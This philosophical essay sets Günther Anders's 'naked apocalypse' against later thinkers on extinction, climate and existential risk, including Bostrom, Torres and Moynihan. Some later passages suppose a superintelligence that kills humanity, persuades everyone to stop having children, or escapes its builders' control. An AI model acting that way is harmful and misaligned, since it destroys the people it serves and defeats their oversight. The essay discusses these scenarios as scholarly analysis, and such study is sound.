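Anders objected to the phrase "suicide of humanity" because in a suicide the killer and the victim are the same person. He thought it nonsense to imagine billions of people deciding their fate with one mind, and he called theorists who describe humanity as free to kill itself "counterfeiters". The wording matters because calling humanity suicidal spreads the blame to everyone and implies that nobody in particular has to be stopped. "Murder" keeps attention on the people who give the orders and build the weapons. It is not an exact fit either, since a war might begin with a false alarm, and even a leader who ordered an attack would probably not mean to kill everyone.

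The French writer Maurice Blanchot came to a similar view in 1964, apparently without knowing Anders's work. His essay "The Apocalypse Is Disappointing" responds to the philosopher Karl Jaspers, who had written that the bomb required a complete change in human beings. According to Soziopolis, Blanchot complained that Jaspers called for this change but did not change himself, since he ended up defending the policy of deterrence. Blanchot argued that humanity does not yet exist as a whole that could decide anything, so it cannot destroy itself, though others can destroy it. He calls the apocalypse disappointing because an end that humanity did not choose as a whole would be a mere fact without meaning.

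Blanchot and Anders disagreed about what might follow from this. Blanchot thought the threat made the idea of a united humanity visible for the first time, and he hoped that such a humanity, communist in the full sense of the word, might one day exist and take charge of its own power. Anders agreed that the bomb had turned people everywhere into neighbours, because anyone could now hit anyone. But he saw this unity as imposed by the danger, and he did not believe any new society could end the danger, since its members would still know how to build the bomb. Anders is more convincing here, because although a united humanity would have fewer reasons for war, a single faction could still break the unity.

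### What the respite is for

Guillaume Paoli, a French philosopher who lives in Berlin, objects that prolonging the respite is not enough when the danger is climate change. Dries and Walker quote him as saying that the concern must be with the shape of the respite itself. The philosopher Marcus Quent, whose essay Soziopolis discusses, gives a reason. Nuclear war is a sudden event that identifiable people plan, and others can unite against it beforehand. The climate catastrophe has already begun, and its effects divide people further. In *Denken in der Endzeit* (2024), Christine Hentschel nevertheless applies Anders's idea of the end times to the Anthropocene, the age in which human beings transform the planet. She looks to him for orientation, for a responsibility that extends further in space and time, and for a wider range of feeling, all of which are still useful when the destruction is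 gradual.

Anders could reply to Paoli that shaping the respite is also the way to prolong it. The calculation above supports him, because surviving another year at the same risk achieves far less than lowering the risk for every later year. Governments lower it by changing how they arm and how they deal with each other. But this reply makes everything else a means to survival, and it leaves open what to do if a brutal world government turned out to be the safest arrangement.

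The Brazilian philosopher Déborah Danowski and anthropologist Eduardo Viveiros de Castro question who is living in a respite. In *Los miedos y los fines… del mundo* (2019) they cite Anders's "time of the end" for the insight that time itself now depends on what people do. But they also take seriously the experience of indigenous peoples, whose world, as Verso's *Eduardo Viveiros de Castro* puts it, "has already ended". Dries and Walker make a related criticism, that people who focus on a final atomic catastrophe easily overlook catastrophes that have already happened or are happening now. In 1946, for example, the American authorities moved the people of Bikini Atoll off their islands to test atomic bombs there, and the community has never been able to resettle the islands permanently.

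Danowski and Viveiros de Castro (2015) observe in *Is There Any World to Come?* that people imagine the end as a separation, in which either the inhabitants or their world disappears. This distinction gives Anders a partial answer. The Bikinians lost their world but lived on to remember it and demand compensation. In the war Anders feared, the inhabitants would disappear, and nobody would be left to do either. But the distinction doesn't justify his claim that hardly anyone before his generation had to think of an end with nothing after it. People who watched an epidemic or an army destroy everyone they knew could think of such an end without the hydrogen bomb.

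Michaël Fœssel objects to more than pessimists mistaking the end of their own world for the end of the world. Lourme (2013) explains in *L'apocalypse qui vient* that, for Fœssel, apocalyptic thinkers treat the future as certain and base present decisions on it. They then offer only survival or the end and leave the details to experts, while democracy needs real alternatives. Fœssel therefore says that when life and world compete, one should choose the world, by which he means a set of relations and possibilities that makes sense to the people who live in it. Politics that serves the world builds what might exist instead of preserving what exists for the sake of life alone.

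The first part of this misdescribes Anders. He says that we live in an uncertain world and that the catastrophe is only possible, while Dupuy wants people to treat it as fixed. Anders could also point out that the dead have no possibilities, so anyone who chooses the world has to choose life as well. The reviewer for Soziopolis adds that thinkers like Anders do imagine other worlds, but they imagine empty and devastated ones to prevent them.

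Fœssel's worry about emergencies is harder to answer. People accept that a government at war postpones elections or censors the press because they expect the war to end. The emergency that Anders describes can end only in the catastrophe he wants to prevent, so anything people postpone until it is over is postponed permanently.

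## Does existential risk describe an end without a kingdom?

Anders thought that the atomic emergency could never end. Many researchers who now study threats to humanity's survival hope that it can, and they also count some outcomes in which humanity survives as catastrophes. Their central term is *existential risk*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in 2002. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) defines it as a risk that threatens "the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or threatens to destroy, drastically and permanently, that life's potential for a desirable future. He expects most of the risk to come from technologies people have yet to develop, including advanced biotechnology and machine intelligence.

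If everyone dies and no other intelligent life takes over, the event is both an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense and a naked apocalypse in Anders's. But the nuclear war Anders had in mind might not kill everyone. Bostrom thinks one might expect survivors to rebuild civilization eventually, even after a global thermonuclear war, and he asks anyone who predicts a permanent collapse to explain why the survivors would fail to rebuild. A nuclear war could therefore kill billions of people without being an existential catastrophe.

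Bostrom also includes cases in which humanity survives but never reaches *technological maturity*, by which he means close to the greatest possible productivity and control over nature. Survivors of a collapse might never recover, or civilizations might rise and fall forever, rather as the Stoics supposed. Humanity might also reach maturity in a form so badly flawed that nobody could repair it. None of these is a naked apocalypse, because people survive to remember the past and have some kind of future.

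The two accounts differ most over what Bostrom calls plateauing. Suppose a stable world government ended war, gave everyone a decent life and blocked new technology, so that humanity stayed slightly above today's level for as long as the earth remained habitable. By Bostrom's definition, this would be an existential catastrophe. Anders hoped only that people would keep preventing the end of the world, which such a government would have achieved.

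The answer is less clear if machines replace us. Bostrom uses "humanity" for all intelligent life that originates on Earth, because he sees no reason to limit what we should value to one biological species. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, also looks beyond the human species and would count "relevantly similar successors" on any planet, though not an unrelated alien civilization. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, points out a problem with Bostrom's definition. If a *superintelligence*, a machine far more capable than any human being, killed us all and carried on alone, "humanity" in his sense would not be extinct. Torres is right, but Bostrom can still call the outcome an existential catastrophe. If the machines had no conscious experience, for instance, he would class it as a flawed form of maturity.

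Anders's test was whether anyone would be left to remember. Machines that merely stored our records would not pass it, because storing records is not remembering. Machines that understood the records and cared about them might spare the dead the second death of being forgotten. If such machines killed humanity, the result would not be a naked apocalypse, since something would follow it, but the people they killed would be unlikely to regard what followed as a kingdom.

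### What would be lost

Bostrom holds that existential catastrophes are especially bad mainly because "they would destroy the future". He quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Parfit thought that most people see the greater difference between peace and the first war, but he saw a greater one between the two wars, because after the second no more people would ever be born.

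Bostrom estimates that if the earth stays habitable for a billion years and supports a billion people at a time, there could be 10¹⁸ years of life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. Lowering the risk by a millionth of a percentage point, or one in 100 million, would then save an expected 100 million lives. The figures are much larger if he includes space colonies and minds that run on computers. The calculation assumes that the value of lives adds up and that a possible person's life counts as much as an actual one's. Someone who thinks we wrong nobody by leaving them unborn can accept the figures and still reject the conclusion.

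Anders also regarded the unborn as lost. In a passage that Torres quotes, he says that the nothingness of what nobody will remember and the nothingness of what will never be will "melt into one single nothingness". But he did not calculate how many future people would be lost, and his argument would be the same if extinction prevented only one more generation from living.

Torres distinguishes *going extinct*, the process of dying out, from *being extinct*, the condition afterwards. On an *equivalence view*, only the process can be bad. On a *further-loss view*, the condition is also bad because of everything it rules out. *Pro-extinctionists* think the condition is better than our continued existence, though most of them oppose killing anyone to bring it about. Torres compares these views by imagining two scenarios, one in which a superintelligence attacks us and another in which it persuades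 everyone, with good arguments, to stop having children, and humanity dies out over 120 years.

| View | The machine kills everyone | Everyone freely stops having children |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Very bad, because of the suffering and early deaths | Not bad |
| Further-loss | Very bad, and worse because of what is lost afterwards | Still very bad |
| Pro-extinctionist | The killing is very bad, but the condition afterwards is an improvement | Good |

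Torres classes Anders as a further-loss theorist. The second death supports this, since it would follow a peaceful dying-out as surely as it would follow a massacre. But Anders also insisted on the word "murder", which applies only when someone kills. So he also had a separate objection to the process of extinction, one that an equivalence theorist can share. Torres, who holds an equivalence view with some qualifications, uses the Promethean gap to explain why people fail to feel how terrible that process would be. To counter the gap, Torres suggests writing out "a million deaths" as "100,000 deaths" ten times over.

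The threat may also harm people who never live to see the end. Hecker (2018), in *Existential Risk and the Technological Understanding of Being*, a Cambridge dissertation, finds this idea in both Anders and Hannah Arendt. Arendt argued in 1954 that courage depends on being mortal, because nobody could bring themselves to risk a life that might otherwise last for ever. She argued that it also depends on being able to count on posterity to remember one's sacrifice. The bomb takes away that assurance just when people need courage most.

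Hecker compares this with a thought experiment by the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, in which we learn that an asteroid will destroy all life on Earth thirty years after our own deaths. Scheffler expects that much of what we do would then seem pointless. But the people in his example know that the end is coming, whereas Anders and Arendt thought the possibility alone was enough to have this effect. Experience since 1945 counts against their view, because people who knew about the bomb have continued to found universities, plant forests and risk their lives for political causes.

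### Who first thought of extinction?

In *X-Risk*, the historian of ideas Moynihan draws much the same distinction as Anders but uses the word "apocalypse" differently. He says an apocalypse provides "the sense of an ending", because it reveals what history was about, while extinction is "the ending of sense", because nobody is left for whom anything could matter. Moynihan would therefore not call Anders's naked apocalypse an apocalypse. Hecker agrees and calls an existential catastrophe an "anti-apocalypse".

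Moynihan (2020), in *Existential risk and human extinction*, dates the discovery of human extinction to the Enlightenment. Before then, he argues, people generally assumed that nature realises every genuine possibility sooner or later, an idea philosophers call the principle of plenitude. On this view, a species that vanished would appear again, so nothing valuable could disappear for good. Moynihan argues that this changed because geologists uncovered catastrophes in the earth's past, demographers began to study humanity as a single vulnerable population, and mathematicians worked out how to reason about distant risks.

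Kant expressed the older attitude in 1763, when he discussed the possibility that the solar system would one day perish and wrote that we should not regret the loss, because nature would make up for it elsewhere. Hecker reports Anders's astonishment that the greatest of moralists could be so unmoved, and takes Kant to imply that humanity has no value in itself. A kinder explanation is plenitude, since someone who believes that the universe will always produce more rational beings has less reason to mourn the ones who perish.

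Torres (2024) borrows Anders's title for the first chapter of *Human Extinction*, starts with the early Greek philosophers and gives Christianity a larger role. Some ancient thinkers could imagine humanity disappearing, though they usually expected it to return. On Torres's account, Christianity then blocked the idea, because beings with immortal souls could not cease to exist and Scripture had already described how history would end. Secularization and science made the idea thinkable again in the nineteenth century.

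Both histories undercut Anders's claim that hardly anyone before his generation had thought of such an end. In Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man* (1826), the survivor of a plague lists the arts and pleasures that have vanished with humanity. The German philosopher Eduard von Hartmann went further and urged people to develop science and technology so that they could eventually extinguish all life in the universe. Anders said the nihilists had never doubted that the world would last, but Hartmann hoped it would not. However, he called this end "redemption", so he had not quite given up the idea of a kingdom.

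But Anders also wrote that his generation was the first that *had* to think about such an end, and this claim holds up better. In Futures Podcast's *Humanity’s Uncertain Future w/ Thomas Moynihan*, the historian Moynihan says people began to worry about natural extinction around 1750 and about causing their own around 1900, and that the second worry became far more common after the Second World War. Earlier writers who foresaw atomic weapons could still expect a kingdom. In H. G. Wells's *The World Set Free* (1914), atomic bombs ruin the great cities and the survivors set up a peaceful world state. Anders is wrong mainly about the date, since in 1945 the United States had only a handful of atomic bombs, far too few to kill everyone. The danger he described became conceivable in the 1950s, with the hydrogen bomb and large arsenals.

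### Does the kingdom return?

Researchers on existential risk also describe what humanity could gain by surviving, such as billions of years of history, settlements on other planets and lives without disease. Some people expect much of this from a *singularity*, a runaway rise in intelligence as machines design ever better machines. An essayist in the Christian magazine Comment calls the singularity a "secularized parousia", in which a benevolent and all-knowing AI comes to live with us and creates heaven on earth. The essayist follows the Catholic thinker Josef Pieper, who argued in 1950 that modern hopes and fears about the future are parts of the Christian story separated from their context.

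Moynihan denies that existential risk is religious prophecy in secular form. Researchers on existential risk assign probabilities rather than announcing how history will end, as a prophet does. Bostrom reports that those who have examined the question typically put the total risk for this century at 10–20%, and he admits that such figures rest heavily on subjective judgement. The good future is also only a possibility, and it does not have to come about through a catastrophe.

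By Anders's definitions, the defenders are right about Bostrom. Christians and revolutionaries expected the kingdom after the catastrophe, while Bostrom expects a good future only if people avoid the catastrophe. He does not share the old faith in inevitable improvement either, but he keeps part of it, because he considers technical progress almost certain and doubts only its benefits. Hecker quotes Bostrom's conjecture that, unless research effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important capability that technology can provide.

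The critics have a stronger case against people who expect the singularity and think it will be good. According to Comment, the inventor Ray Kurzweil answered "Not yet" when asked whether God exists. A sudden break in history that leads to immortality has both parts of the old pattern, the end and the kingdom, even if nobody dies. Some researchers also use "eucatastrophe" for an event after which the future is worth much more than before. J. R. R. Tolkien coined the word for the sudden happy turn in a story, and his greatest example was the Resurrection.

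But a belief can have religious origins and still be true. The Comment essayist and Anders disagree less about history than about what humans can do. The essayist writes that Christians believe "we do not have the power to end the world", while Anders's central claim is that we do. Settling that question requires studying weapons and other technologies rather than the Book of Revelation.

Hecker discusses a related accusation by Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues, who argued in 2012 that belief in the singularity is *fideism*, faith that goes beyond the evidence. They attacked the argument that people will build a machine as intelligent as themselves, which will build a more intelligent one, which will in turn build one that vastly surpasses us. They objected that a sharp toddler could still outtalk any computer and that nobody could say what the greater intelligence would consist of. The first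 objection was fair at the time, but language models have made it obsolete. The second is weak, because anyone can see that a chess program beats every grandmaster, even if they don't know what makes it better.

Hecker sees a confidence in science here rather than a religious impulse. Researchers argue that human-level machine intelligence is possible "in principle" because the brain is a physical object and already produces intelligence. Hecker connects this argument with Heidegger's view that modern technology makes everything appear as material to be ordered and used. Hecker also finds in it the assumption, which Arendt and Anders criticised, that everything is possible and that people will eventually do whatever is possible. The argument from the brain is reasonable, whatever one thinks of Heidegger. It is much more doubtful that people will eventually do whatever is possible. Anyone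 who believes this has little reason to ask whether people should build such machines, whereas Anders's product strike depends on people being able to refuse such work.

### A way out of the respite

Some researchers hope that superintelligence will make humanity safe. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which Hecker quotes, predicts that superintelligence could virtually eliminate natural risks such as asteroid impacts and reduce the risks from other technologies. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, argued in 2008 that being fairly good at avoiding disaster would not get humanity through another million years. He called smarter-than-human intelligence the way out of our "high-mortality phase". Anders, by contrast, had said that no other age could replace the time of the end. Hecker compares the machine Bostrom and Yudkowsky hope for to an artificial Atlas, who would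 take over a responsibility too heavy for human beings.

This hope is closer to a kingdom in Anders's sense than Bostrom's vast numbers of future lives are, because it is for a lasting state in which the danger is over. But the same writers count superintelligence among the greatest dangers. Yudkowsky has since become far more pessimistic, and according to Torres he puts the chance of annihilation above 95%.

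Hecker concludes that, on this view, humanity can rescue itself only by ending itself, because any future with superintelligence would be "post-human". This conflates human extinction with life among machines more intelligent than us. People living that way might lose their independence or their pride, but they would be alive and could remember their grandparents.

Hecker also compares Yudkowsky's fears with Anders's description of the bomb. Anders imagined that if the bomb could speak, it would say that it was all the same whether the world existed or not, since radiation can poison people, bread, books and forests equally. Yudkowsky wrote that an AI might neither hate nor love you, but that "you are made out of atoms" it could use for something else. Both describe killing without hatred, but a nuclear attack needs people to order it and carry it out, so Anders could appeal to them to refuse.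 If a superintelligence had escaped its builders' control, there would be no crew to appeal to, and people would have to refuse earlier, while they were still building it.

### Anders and AI today

Most of the essays in the Political Theology Network's 2026 symposium *Günther Anders Today* are less concerned with extinction than with what people become while they use AI. In *Technological Totalitarianism*, also published by the Political Theology Network, the political theorist Elke Schwarz understands human obsolescence as an erosion of what makes us human. In her account, people measure themselves by speed, scale and efficiency, at which machines beat them, and let AI systems decide who gets a job or even who lives. She quotes Anders on machines that "whirr and hum and assume responsibility" while their makers wash their hands in innocence.

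Political Theology Network's *Günther Anders as Prophet* uses the example of autonomous weapons. Their supporters claim that a weapon programmed with the laws of war would never commit a massacre like the one at My Lai in 1968. The essayist replies that we may never know whether it would intervene like Hugh Thompson, the American pilot who landed his helicopter between the soldiers and the villagers. But the example also gives the supporters some support, since Thompson had to intervene against human soldiers. Political Theology Network's *On the Soul and Its Discontents* discusses Anders's suggestion that people need new "spiritual exercises" to help them comprehend what they can now do. Torres's way of writing out large numbers is a modest example of such an exercise.

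Schwarz also draws on Anders's 1964 open letter to Klaus Eichmann, whose father Adolf had organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps. Anders warned that the whole world was turning into a machine in which people would be parts, raw material or waste. He called the completed system the "millenarian empire of technological totalitarianism". The phrase recalls the Nazis' thousand-year Reich, and *Reich* is also the word for "kingdom" in the German title of Anders's essay. So Anders imagined something like Bostrom's permanently ruined survival, though he described it as a terrible kingdom rather than a naked apocalypse. Schwarz adds that once people count as mere parts of a system, it becomes easier to kill those the system does not need. The Nazi camps show that this can happen, but companies have treated workers as replaceable parts for two centuries, mostly without killing those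 they dismissed.

A writer for Public Discourse thinks AI and transhumanism, the movement to transform human beings through technology, have widened the question Anders raised about the bomb, whether humanity should continue to exist. Hardly anyone who built nuclear weapons wanted humanity to die out. But Torres points out that someone can promise to prevent "human extinction" while working to replace our species with a posthuman one. Such a person does not have apocalypse blindness in the usual sense, because he can picture a world without *Homo sapiens* and welcomes it. He expects something better to follow, so for him the end of our species would not be a naked apocalypse.
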